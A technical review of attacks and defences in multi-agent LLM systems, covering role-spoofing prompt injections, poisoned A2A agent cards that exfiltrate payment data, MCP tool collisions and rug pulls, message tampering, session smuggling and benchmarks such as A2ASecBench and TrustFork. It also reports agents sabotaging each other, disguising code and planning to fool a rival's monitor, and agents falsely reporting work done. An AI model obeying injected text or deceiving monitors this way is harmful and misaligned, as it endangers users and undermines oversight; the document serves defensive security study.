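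Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, showed a similar gap. After fine-tuning against misleading style, it resisted every new attack of that type but none that forged the markers in its own template. After fine-tuning against forged markers, it resisted all of those attacks but none based on style. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on both types may stop the attacks they studied. They doubt that more examples would guarantee that a model follows the correct rule, because another imitation might still rely on a cue that the examples missed.

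### Marking the source more strongly

The simplest remedy is to put a notice around tool output telling the model to treat it as data. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) describes a framework for security-testing agents that used such a notice, but malicious web pages still hijacked its agents. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the model even took the notice as a sign that the content was trustworthy. The attacks show that the notice failed, but showing that it made things worse would require a comparison with runs that had no notice. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning later added four layers of defence, which stopped all of their own attacks.

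Chang, Jun and Lee tried to defend against injections by putting delimiters around the data, adding warnings, and repeating the user's instruction. Even with these defences, forged templates succeeded more often than plain injections did without them. The model has to interpret a notice in ordinary text as it does any other passage, and an attacker can write similar notices.

*Role embeddings* (Panickssery and Ackerman, 2025) proposes adding a vector for the role to every token, and compares this to colouring in the text by speaker. An attacker's text cannot change this label. The label is also present at every token, whereas a marker at the start of a message can be thousands of tokens away from the sentence that the model is processing.

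*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) uses a rotation for the same purpose. It splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). Instruction tokens keep their original vectors. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use the difference.

In tests on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, rotation lowered the average success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The higher rates are for models that received markers and a prompt that separated instructions from data. An earlier method, which added a learned vector instead of rotating, did barely better than the markers. A reader's comment on *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* points out that its inventors had reported robustness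 gains of up to 18.68%, so the benefit appears to depend on the method and the test.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each role a separate stream of tokens. The model reads all the streams in parallel, and text in one stream cannot open a turn in another. On one set of injections, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 42% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 81% to 42% for a 4-billion-parameter one. On Gandalf, a test in which the attacker keeps trying to extract one secret, the attack success rate stayed above 95%.

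Separate streams clearly identify the source of each input, but injections still succeeded 42% of the time, which shows that a model can still follow instructions from the wrong stream. Su and colleagues used small models and little training data. They also placed their injections in the user's stream, so their security test did not cover a tool that imitates the user. Edelman and colleagues note that the published tests of role embeddings and separate streams do not include forged special tokens.

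### Checking the model against the harness

The harness already records where each message came from, and Edelman and colleagues use this information to build a detector. If the model internally treats part of a tool's output as text from the user, the harness can flag the mismatch.

The first detection method was to ask the model who had sent a passage. The model answered wrongly exactly when an injection had misled it, so wrong answers were a good way to detect successful injections. But when the attacker added an instruction about how to answer, the share of injections detected this way fell from 100% to 25% for Qwen3.5-27B and to zero for Gemma 4 31B.

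A probe reads the model's activations and does not depend on its answer. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on conversations made of random tokens, in which style carries no information about the speaker. The probe scores every token in a tool's output. The alarm depends on the highest score, so an attacker cannot hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text.

For both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections, though the test counted only injections that had misled the model at least once in eight runs. The probes raised no false alarms on 2,156 clean messages from AgentDojo, the testbed and a public set of agent conversations. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.14%, or roughly one in 700, which would mean several false alarms a day for an agent that reads thousands of tool results daily. Probes trained on actual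 injections did worse, and so did probes built by Ye and colleagues' method, even though Edelman and colleagues picked the best of more than a hundred versions.

The detector needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a closed model through an API has to rely on the provider to run it. It also detects only role spoofing. If a tool's output persuades the agent to do something without pretending to be the user, the source the model perceives matches the one the harness recorded, so the detector doesn't flag it.

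## Agents and tools that misdescribe themselves

An agent card can influence an orchestrator without imitating the user. Vendors write cards for an orchestrator's model to read and act on, so a false claim in a card appears where the model normally gets information about an agent's skills. MCP servers' descriptions of their tools work in much the same way.

### What a card contains

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires a card to include the agent's name, a description, a version number, at least one address for reaching the agent, the kinds of input and output it handles, and a list of skills. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords. The organisation's name is optional, so a vendor can publish a valid card without stating who runs the agent.

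A separate field, capabilities, covers protocol features such as streaming partial results. An orchestrator that asks for a feature the agent lacks should get an error, so a false entry there is soon discovered. A falsely claimed skill can go unnoticed for much longer, because an agent that is bad at planning routes can still return something that looks like a route.

When a model chooses the agent, the harness shows it the names and descriptions from all the cards, and the model picks one. The harness then sends the task to the address on that agent's card. If the model picked a copy of a trusted card with a different address, the harness would send the task to somebody else. The security company Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing, according to Ghumare.

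### An agent that claimed to be good at everything

An attacker who takes over one agent in a company's system sees only the tasks that the orchestrator sends to that agent. *Agent In the Middle* describes how SpiderLabs, a team of security testers at LevelBlue, tried in 2025 to attract all the other tasks by exaggerating the agent's abilities on its card.

The tester set up an orchestrator and four dummy agents with canned answers. One repeated whatever it received, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was the rogue. The rogue's card described it as highly capable at every kind of task and included an instruction to always choose it. The tester then asked what one pound was worth in dollars. The model's written reasoning identified the currency converter as directly relevant, but the model picked the rogue for its "general superiority and priority".

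This was one question to an unnamed model. The card also contained both a boast and an instruction, and both appear in the model's reasoning, so the boast alone might not have been enough. Still, the model gave a lot of weight to the rogue agent's self-description. Under signalling theory, that description should carry no weight, because the agent sought every job regardless of its skill.

LevelBlue's main advice is to lock down the agents and watch every input. That makes it harder to take over an agent, but it doesn't change how the orchestrator chooses between agents. A handwritten routing table would have sent the question to the currency converter, whatever the rogue's card contained. But a table covers only agents the developer already knows. An orchestrator that has to find new agents itself needs better evidence than the card, such as the result of a trial job.

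### A description that the model obeyed

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* described an attack in March 2026 that works once the orchestrator's model reads the agent's card, whereas SpiderLabs' rogue agent had to be chosen for a task before it could see the user's data.

The orchestrator in this test had already stored its remote agents' cards, one of which had instructions for the model in its description. A user then asked for a hotel booking and gave a name, destination, dates and payment card details. The harness gave the model this request, all the stored agent cards word for word, and a set of tools, including one that could send data to outside web addresses.

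The model followed the instructions on the card. It sent the whole booking, including the payment details, to the attacker's address, and then delegated the booking to the hotel agent as the user wanted. The model had permission to use the tool at each step. Since the booking went ahead, the user would probably not have noticed anything.

The model read every stored agent card, so the malicious card could presumably have belonged to an agent with no part in the booking. That would be more worrying, because a hotel agent that wins a booking receives the guest's details anyway. Keysight's test shows that the attack can work, but not how often, because Keysight gives no success rate. It also doesn't name the model, and it sells software that simulates the attack.

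Keysight blames orchestrators that put agent cards into the model's input without strictly separating them from instructions. In the README of its sample code, *a2a samples*, the A2A project also warns developers to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted input, and gives the example of a card whose crafted text ends up in a prompt.

Labeling the cards as data is a weak way to follow this advice, because attacks on tool output often succeeded despite such labels. Limiting what the model can do while it reads the cards is more reliable. If the model has no tools at that stage and can only answer with an agent's number, a malicious card may still get its agent chosen, but it can't make the model send payment details anywhere. The harness can also restrict outgoing requests to the addresses of approved agents. In Keysight's test, that would have blocked the transfer regardless of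 the model's output.

### Six attacks on A2A's sample code

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks like these succeed by testing six of them on a system built from the A2A project's official samples. An orchestrator and three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled tasks in travel, healthcare and finance. A language model generated 100 test cases per domain for each of five attacks. The researchers also ran 100 harmless tasks per domain, which they used to measure the damage from the sixth attack, capability cloaking.

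They then repeated four of the attacks with NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA filter, placed between the user and the system. The ranges below cover the three domains.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card spoofing | Adds near-copies of a real card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent with functions its card omits | 100% | Not tested |
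| Half-open task flooding | Opens many tasks that wait for input and never get it | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Gets agents to refine each other's results endlessly | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Gets an agent to fetch a link into a private network | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Puts code into a result that a browser will display | 100% | 91–94% |

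Li and colleagues classify spoofing and cloaking as supply chain manipulation because both exploit how an orchestrator finds and admits agents. The other four attacks exploit how A2A handles tasks and results. In two of them, request forgery and script injection, an honest orchestrator passes the harmful material from the attacker to the victim.

In the spoofing test, five models had to pick the real card out of eleven. The other ten were near-copies that each differed from it in one detail, such as a lookalike letter or the version number. The models chose a copy 82% of the time on average, but choosing at random would yield a copy 91% of the time, so the high rate mostly reflects the number of copies.

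The same applies to a follow-up in which the success rate rose from 76% with three copies to 87% with five and 95% with seven. Random choice would give 75%, 83% and 88%. These results suggest that the models could barely tell a real card from a near-copy, which is a sounder conclusion than Li and colleagues' view that even a few more copies make discovery fail almost every time. In some cases nobody could have identified the real card, because if two cards differ only in their version numbers, nothing on either shows which is genuine.

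To test capability cloaking, Li and colleagues placed one agent with a harmless-looking card in an otherwise honest system, and counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect it. The agent was instructed to make up its answers and openly label them as fabricated, but the system did not react. Scores on the harmless tasks fell by between 20% and 32%, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. These drops are the benchmark's best evidence of harm from a misleading card, because they measure the effect on users making ordinary requests.

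The rates of 100% come from tests on the A2A project's samples, which the project offers as demonstration code, so they describe a system without the defences that the project tells developers to add. Some of the success criteria are also lenient. For example, a script injection counted as a success once the marked result reached the client, whether or not a browser ran any code.

The filter's results provide little evidence of how well it would work against misleading cards. Li and colleagues did not test it on the two card attacks, and a card that the orchestrator fetches from elsewhere would not pass through a filter between the user and the system.

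Ordinary software can catch much of what fooled the models in the spoofing test. It can compare an address character by character with the vendor's known address, and flag a letter from another alphabet that looks the same as the correct one. Li and colleagues also want cards that clients can verify cryptographically, which would help a client that already knows the vendor's key.

A registry could run these checks once for all its users. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* mentions company catalogues and public marketplaces that can set their own access controls and trust policies. When developers connect agents directly in code, there is no discovery step for a fake card to exploit. This is why Li and colleagues could not run either card attack on LangGraph, a framework without automatic discovery.

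A cloaked agent would pass all of these checks because its card is valid. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring agents while they work and flagging behaviour that doesn't match the card. This monitoring covers only what passes between the two systems, so it might detect a made-up answer or an unexpected request, but not a vendor secretly keeping a copy of the data.

### Two tools with the same name

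MCP tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), so two servers can both offer a tool called "search". An attacker can create such a clash deliberately, as in Cisco's example of the fake database tool. An attacker can also pick a similar name, according to Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, measured how often a client calls the wrong server. In their scenario, an assistant has to authorise a merchant's payment through a bank-approved provider. The client is connected to that provider's server and to an attacker's, and both offer a payment tool with the same name. The attacker can make a server visible to the client but cannot break into the client's machine, intercept its traffic or defeat encryption.

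Anbiaee and colleagues kept the task constant and varied how the client chose between the tools. Under "first match", the client took the first tool of that name on its list. Under "best match", it scored each tool's description against the task and chose the higher-scoring one, breaking ties at random.

| Rule | Condition | Calls to the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|
| First match | Approved provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
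| First match | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match | Only the provider's description has cues of trustworthiness | 0 of 100 |
| Best match | Only the attacker's description has such cues | 100 of 100 |
| Best match | Descriptions identical | 52 of 100 |

First match gave the same results whether the list came from a fixed configuration or from a registry directory ordered by file name.

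The experiment shows that the outcome depended entirely on things an attacker may be able to influence, such as a file name or the wording of a description. None of the rules checked who ran the server. The figures don't estimate how often payments are misdirected in practice. In the first four rows the rule fixes the outcome, so a hundred trials are no more informative than one, and the last row is a coin toss.

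Model Context Protocol recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to the front of each tool's name. This identifier should not be the name the server gives itself, because another server can use the same name. The agent framework Agno added an optional prefix for each server in November 2025, announced in *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025). OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI has also adopted separate namespaces, according to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026).

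Prefixes prevent a call to one server's tool from accidentally going to another's, but the model still has to choose which tool to call. If a user asks for the bank's approved payment tool, the model still sees two candidates and may choose between them by their descriptions. For an action like a payment, the developer can remove that choice by allowing only one named server to handle it. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool's identity to its provider with certificates or signatures, but leave the design to future work.

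Even with unique names, one server can interfere with another's tools. A malicious tool's description can include instructions for the model to use a trusted server's tool differently, much as Keysight's card affected a booking. Corgea's *Securing Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* recounts a 2025 demonstration in which a malicious server ran alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp and redirected the user's message history to an attacker. Corgea says such instructions can also appear in parameter names or default values, so a reviewer who reads only the descriptions would miss them.

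### Tools that change after approval

The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show people which tools a model can use and ask them to confirm operations. A person who approves a tool is approving its current description. The server can later change its list of tools, and a client that has subscribed to updates should receive a notification. The notification doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one.

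Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. In Corgea's account, a tool's description is clean at installation and changes in a later version or on a later connection. Anbiaee and colleagues consider updates a weak point of MCP more generally, because the protocol does not require servers to sign updates or clients to stay on a fixed version.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package on the public software registry npm, was secretly copying its users' emails to an outside address. The package let agents send email through the service Postmark and used Postmark's name, but Postmark had not published it. It was also a rug pull, since earlier versions had worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that put a hidden recipient on every message. Koi's scanning software flagged the change in behaviour.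 The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

Users had two reasons to trust this package, its name and its record of working properly. Anyone could have taken the name by registering it first. The record also took little effort to build, because the publisher had reused Postmark's own open-source code and only had to leave it unchanged for a while. In signalling theory, a good history is strong evidence only if building it takes a mimic more effort than the eventual theft is worth.

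*Is MCP Killing Your Security?* recommends pinning, which means staying on a fixed version of a server and verifying its checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from the software's files that changes if the files do. A user who had pinned an earlier, harmless version of postmark-mcp would have kept it until they chose to upgrade. Someone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code, so the guide also recommends an allowlist of audited servers.

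A client can pin descriptions too, by storing a checksum of each one at approval and asking the user again if it changes. That would not have caught the hidden recipient, which required no change to any description. Pinning also holds back security fixes along with malicious updates. It works best for software that runs on the user's own machine, because the operator of a remote server can replace the code behind an unchanged description, and the client has no files to check.

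### Flaws in the protocol and flaws in the deployment

Who has to fix these weaknesses depends on whether they belong to the protocols or to the systems built on them. One test is whether a client that followed every recommendation in the specification would still be exposed.

By that test, Keysight's attack exploited a flaw in the deployment. The orchestrator trusted text that the A2A project tells developers not to trust, and its model had a tool for sending data to outside addresses. The name collision is harder to classify. A client that added its own server prefixes, as the maintainers recommend, would not confuse the two payment tools. But the prefixes are optional, and because MCP has no standard way to tie a tool to its provider, each developer has to devise one. Even a perfect client would be exposed to a false claim of skill, but no protocol could prevent that, because a message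 format cannot establish how well an agent plans routes.

The maintainers of both protocols leave much of the security work to developers. The A2A project's disclaimer covers messages, results and task statuses as well as agent cards. Model Context Protocol's maintainers accept reports of flaws in the specification or its official software, such as ways around authentication, but they do not count certain intentional behaviours as vulnerabilities. One of the most common of these behaviours is a client starting a server on its own machine. The server may then have the same privileges as the client, so a user who installs a malicious server may already have given it that access.

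Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* takes a similar view. It calls A2A "robust and secure by design" and attributes the risk to how developers implement and manage it. The post is not independent, because a team from Google, which created A2A, helped coordinate it. LevelBlue, which has no such connection, also writes that the protocol isn't necessarily at fault.

Li and colleagues argue that the main failures come from what A2A leaves undefined, including how to bind an identity to an agent. They report that similar attacks on the Agent Network Protocol succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers. An internet draft by Mohiuddin is therefore wrong to state that the specification contains no binding security requirements. The specification's guidance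 on handling clashing tool names, however, is only a recommendation.

Both sides compare A2A to HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol. Palo Alto Networks uses the comparison to argue that a sound protocol still depends on careful implementation, while Li and colleagues use it to argue for a more secure version of A2A. It supports Li and colleagues in one respect, because web browsers check a site's certificate by default and warn the user if the check fails, whereas the A2A specification only recommends that clients verify a card's signature. The official software includes functions for this, but Ghumare notes that developers have to connect them themselves.

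## Messages between agents in a team

After an orchestrator chooses its agents, it has to decide how much to trust their messages. According to *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), current systems often assume a baseline of trust between agents. Inter-agent trust exploitation takes advantage of this assumption by making a harmful request reach an agent from another agent on its team instead of from an outside source. It works best if models trust other agents more than they trust users or documents.

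### One command through three channels

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried three ways to get 18 models to install malware on a test machine. In the first, the user's message contained the malicious command, and the agent that received it had command-line access. In the second, the user asked an ordinary question, and a document the agent looked up contained the command in hidden text. In the third, an agent without command-line access read such a document and passed the command to a second agent that had access.

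In the latest version of the paper, 94.4% of the models ran the malware when the malicious prompt came from a user, 83.3% when it came from a document and 100% when it came from a fellow agent. The researchers tried six variants of the prompt up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. With so many tries, nearly every model fails at least once, so the percentages barely distinguish the channels. The whole difference between the user and the fellow agent comes from one model, Llama 4, which refused all six variants from the user but followed four of them from the agent.

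The paper's detailed results also record which variants worked on which model, and adding them up gives a finer comparison.

| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once | Variants that worked, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Fellow agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

By this count, models obeyed a fellow agent much more often than a document, but only slightly more often than a user. Six models ran more variants for the agent than for the user, five ran fewer, and seven ran the same number. The largest increases were in models that had been cautious with users. Llama 4 was one of them, Claude Opus 4 went from two variants to five, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from one to four. Many of the others had already run nearly everything the user sent, so they had little room to increase.

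An earlier version of the paper reported a much wider gap. Of 17 models, 41.2% ran the malware when the command came from a user, 52.9% when it came from a document and 82.4% when it came from a fellow agent. That version used a single malicious command. When the researchers tried more variants, the figure for users more than doubled, so much of the original gap probably came from the choice of command.

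The remaining gap may also have a cause other than trust. In the first two channels, urgent and manipulative wording surrounded the command, which may have made some models more likely to refuse. The second agent in the third channel received the command without that wording, and its system message told it that other agents would invoke it to complete operations. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security rules to other agents, but some models may refuse suspicious wording from anyone. A test in which the user sent the bare command would have helped separate these explanations.

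In a follow-up with three of the models, the researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only for a simple network test. The attack still worked through the user and the document, but it no longer worked through the fellow agent, because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. When the researchers gave the agents a more flexible tool, the attack worked through the fellow agent on all three models again. The attack's success therefore depended at least as much on what the second agent could do as on who made the request.

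### Altering messages in transit

An attacker can also rewrite the messages between agents without tampering with the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this Agent-in-the-Middle. LevelBlue uses the same name for something different, its test of an exaggerated agent card.

In an attack designed by He and colleagues, the attacker intercepts the messages addressed to one agent but cannot tamper with anything else. The attacker's language model reads each message, writes an instruction that suits the victim's role, and revises its approach after every exchange. The researchers tested the attack on teams of GPT-4o agents that answered multiple-choice questions or wrote code. The attacker tried either to change the team's output in a particular way, such as causing a wrong answer or adding an extra function to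 the code, or to make the team refuse to help at all. Across all the teams and tasks, the attack succeeded between 41% and 99% of the time.

The success rate depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, where each agent receives messages only from the one before it, the attacker got the intended change at least 77% of the time. In teams where every agent could talk to every other, the rate on multiple-choice questions was 44% to 73%, a drop that He and colleagues attribute to honest agents challenging the wrong answer. Agents objected less to an extra function in the code, probably because the program still worked.

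Discussion is less useful when the attacker reaches the last speaker. In one three-agent team that answered biology questions, the attack succeeded 43.9% of the time when it went through the second speaker and 95.3% when it went through the third. The third agent spoke last, so no other agent could object before a judge model read the discussion and chose the answer.

He and colleagues also attacked two published systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of a software company. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time through every role. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer. He and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and the expected output of each phase of work. The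 chief technology officer and the programmer also take part directly in writing the code. Their role in coding can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time through MetaGPT's product manager, who doesn't write code.

These results assume an attacker who can read and change messages in transit. Encryption between servers keeps outsiders from doing this, and signed messages would let the recipient detect changes made by an intermediary. He et al. did not test either defence.

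### Steering the orchestrator through reports

An orchestrator decides what happens next partly from its subagents' reports, for example that a step is finished, has failed or needs another agent. Control-flow hijacking manipulates these reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes an attack on a user whose agents come across malicious content online or in local files during routine work. The content changes the information that the agents use to coordinate, so the orchestrator sends work where the attacker wants it. A subagent can cause this just by accurately relaying what it read.

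Control-flow hijacking differs from Prompt Infection, an older attack that Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari described in 2024. In Prompt Infection, a malicious instruction copies itself from one agent to the next and corrupts what each one produces. Control-flow hijacking needs no copies because the orchestrator already has the authority to direct the other agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* reports that control-flow hijacking works even when earlier attacks fail against the same models and software.

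*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of misleading an orchestrator with false reports. The team had ten agents, including a planner, two researchers, a reviewer and a critic. In the first attack, the planner signalled that the task was complete, and the attack counted as successful if the team carried out less than half of its plan. It succeeded 81% to 86% of the time, depending on which of three models the agents used. In the second, the orchestrator received poisoned plans and fake verdicts from the reviewer and the critic, and accepted them without verification 79% to 83% of the time.

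False reports also occur without an attacker. Bappy and colleagues studied 147 recorded runs of ordinary agent systems and found 56 in which an agent ended the task before completing its plan. In another pattern, an agent credited a finding to "our internal investigation" by a search agent, but the log contains no call to that agent. A reader of the final answer would have no reason to doubt the claim, but software could check it against the log.

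The attack figures are only approximate. The text describes prompt injection as the most effective of four attacks, but prompt injection's success rate of 61% to 72% is the lowest. The text also reports 20 tasks, but the stated number of runs fits 30.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the structure of the team and hardly at all on the model. However, their formal argument defines success as the absence of a check between agents, so it excludes the model from the start. Their three models did give similar results, but in tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, the number of variants that worked for a user ranged from none to all six, depending on the model. The choice of model can evidently matter a great deal when the request is openly harmful.

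### Extra turns in an open session

A2A lets a remote agent pause during a task to ask for more information. In October 2025, Unit 42 showed how a malicious agent can use this to slip extra requests into the conversation, and named the technique agent session smuggling. The client trusts these requests because they arrive during a task it started.

Unit 42 built a financial assistant that delegated requests for market news to a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked seemingly harmless questions before delivering the news. In its answers, the financial assistant gradually disclosed the user's chat history, its own instructions and the details of its tools. In the second, the research assistant added requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. The user probably wouldn't have noticed either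 attack, because an ordinary chat window shows only the final answer.

The two demonstrations don't include success rates, and Unit 42 had not seen attackers use the technique. Any protocol that keeps a conversation open would allow it, so the technique does not depend on a flaw in A2A. MCP servers offer less opportunity for it because they generally handle each call separately and don't run a model that could adapt its questions. The risk is also lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

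A signed agent card would not have prevented the attack in either demonstration. The research assistant was the agent its card described, but it misused a conversation the client had opened with it.

### A substitute in an agent's place

According to Bappy and colleagues, current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow, so any process that answers a call to the researcher agent counts as that agent. If a call fails and the orchestrator repeats it, a different process could answer the second time with nothing in the exchange to reveal the change, a problem they call silent agent substitution.

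To test this attack, the researchers replaced legitimate agents with agents under the attacker's control, up to two of the three working in parallel. The attack counted as successful if later agents accepted the substitute's output and passed it on, which happened 76% to 78% of the time across the three models. Final answers suffered less than under the other attacks because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false material. But teams rarely recovered once the attack had succeeded, with a best recovery rate of 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

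Bappy and colleagues found the weakness behind this attack in 77 of the 147 ordinary runs, though none of these runs involved an actual substitution. In 45 of them, for example, agents repeated failed tool calls without verifying that the same endpoint had answered. Based on the paper's percentages, about a third of the 77 runs came from a benchmark with a single agent, where there was no other agent to replace.

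The experiment also began with the substitutes already in place. If all the agents run inside one company's software, an attacker who can replace one probably controls much more than that agent. Substitution is a more realistic concern when calls go to other companies' servers. If the harness checked the agent's own credential on every call, including retries, it would detect a substitute that lacked the credential.

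### Newer models and lying colleagues

Lupinacci and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives results for newer ones. In each run, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions between them, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable.

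Newer Claude models were generally better at judging fellow agents. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. These results don't show whether the gap between how models treat fellow agents and users has narrowed, because Anthropic did not test the same lies coming from a user. The scouts also supplied false facts, while the fellow agent in the malware tests passed on a harmful command, and a model might be good at rejecting false facts but not harmful commands, or the reverse.

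To find out whether a model trusts another model's message, researchers have to measure what it does with the message, because its own account of its trust is unreliable. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to a psychological trust questionnaire with their behaviour, such as how easily another model persuaded them and how willing they were to cooperate financially. The correlations ranged from small to strongly negative.

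In another Anthropic experiment, agents deceived each other without any attacker. Anthropic had three instances of the same model convert one program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some disguised their own code as another agent's. One instance of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its server report a rival's language during status checks, so that the rival's monitoring software would mistake it for the rival's own server. The monitor relied on the server's description of itself, much as an orchestrator relies on an agent card. Newer models were again better at resolving the situation, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

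### Defences and their costs

Limiting an agent's tools is the defence with the most direct evidence, although the evidence comes from only the three models in the follow-up by Lupinacci and colleagues. They suggest going further by putting a separate program between the model and its tools to analyse each command before it runs. An agent with narrow tools can do fewer jobs, but the researchers did not measure this loss.

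Filters can catch some attacks before an agent acts on them. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks on a sample application on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. A tester posing as an ordinary user persuaded a supervising agent to forward instructions unchanged to a specialist agent, which then created a fraudulent refund ticket. Amazon's built-in filter stopped every attack in the demonstration once the testers switched it on. Because the attack began with a user's message, the result does not show how well the filter would handle a message from a malicious agent. Unit 42 also gives no figures for false alarms or delays.

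To defend against session smuggling, Unit 42 recommends that a person approve every sensitive action. The approval request should appear in a fixed part of the application or in a separate notification, where the model cannot influence it. In the second demonstration, the user would then have seen an order for ten shares instead of an agent's explanation of why the order was necessary. Unit 42 did not measure how long these approvals take or how often people approve requests without reading them.

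It also suggests that the client compare each new request with the user's original request and end the session if the subject changes. This should catch the share purchase, which had nothing to do with a request for news. The questions in the first demonstration would be harder to catch, because each looked like a reasonable clarification.

Message-level trust management is more flexible than a fixed rule. The harness keeps a score for each sender, raises or lowers it as reports prove right or wrong, and uses it to decide whether to act on the next message. The required reliability depends on the stakes. In the worked example of the vendors, the threshold rises from 90% to 99% if the possible loss is 990 instead of 90, so a subagent that is right 95% of the time would be reliable enough only at the lower stakes.

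One of the two baselines in Anthropic's scout experiment is a simple rule that favours agreement by ignoring a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. The rule works because the scouts' reports overlap. When only one agent knows something, no other agent can confirm it, so a rule that favours agreement will discount it.

A second experiment by Anthropic indicates how much harm this could do. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and each agent also had facts that only it knew and that the group needed to find the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. The groups failed both because agents did not press the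 facts that only they knew and because the others stuck to the apparent consensus. More suspicion of claims made by only one agent would help against a lying scout but make these group failures worse, so Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can solve both problems.

A score also reflects only an agent's past behavior. An attacker who hijacks a reliable agent, or takes its place in the workflow, starts with the score that agent earned.

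## Model names as grounds for authority

A subagent with no track record can still gain some initial trust by displaying the name of a well-known model. Harnesses often show the orchestrator which model runs each subagent, because models differ in skill and price. When the orchestrator picks a subagent for a task, it also grants the permissions that go with the task, such as the right to change files. But an attacker can falsify the displayed name, as with the spoofed agent cards. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built TrustFork, a benchmark that tests whether orchestrators grant permissions based on these names.

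### One risky subagent in four

Each TrustFork task gives an orchestrator four subagents and a user's request, such as freeing disk space with an installed clean-up script. The orchestrator cannot change the files itself; only subagents it has authorised can. Three of the subagents serve the user, while the fourth has a private instruction to ignore the danger in the task, carry out an attack hidden in the task, or seek more control.

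The harness either hides the subagents' identities or shows one of three labels: the model's name, its tier (frontier or efficient), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Each label has a true and a false version, but the models behind the labels stay the same. For example, when the family labels are false, the harness tells a GLM orchestrator that a GLM subagent is from another family and that a GPT subagent is from its own.

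Some tasks let the orchestrator consult any number of subagents, while others require exactly two or all four. Seven displays, three risky goals and three consultation rules make 63 tasks for each of 30 scenarios, or 1,890 in total. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, which combined eight orchestrator models with three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator consulted subagents as the task required.

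### What changed with the labels

In the eight OpenCode systems, orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed ones. The difference was much smaller at later stages. With reversed labels, the risky subagent received work in 77.7% of tasks, up from 62.3%, and its response determined what the system executed in 25.3%, up from 18.1%. Swapping two model names had a similar effect on which subagent received work, but reversing the tiers had little effect.

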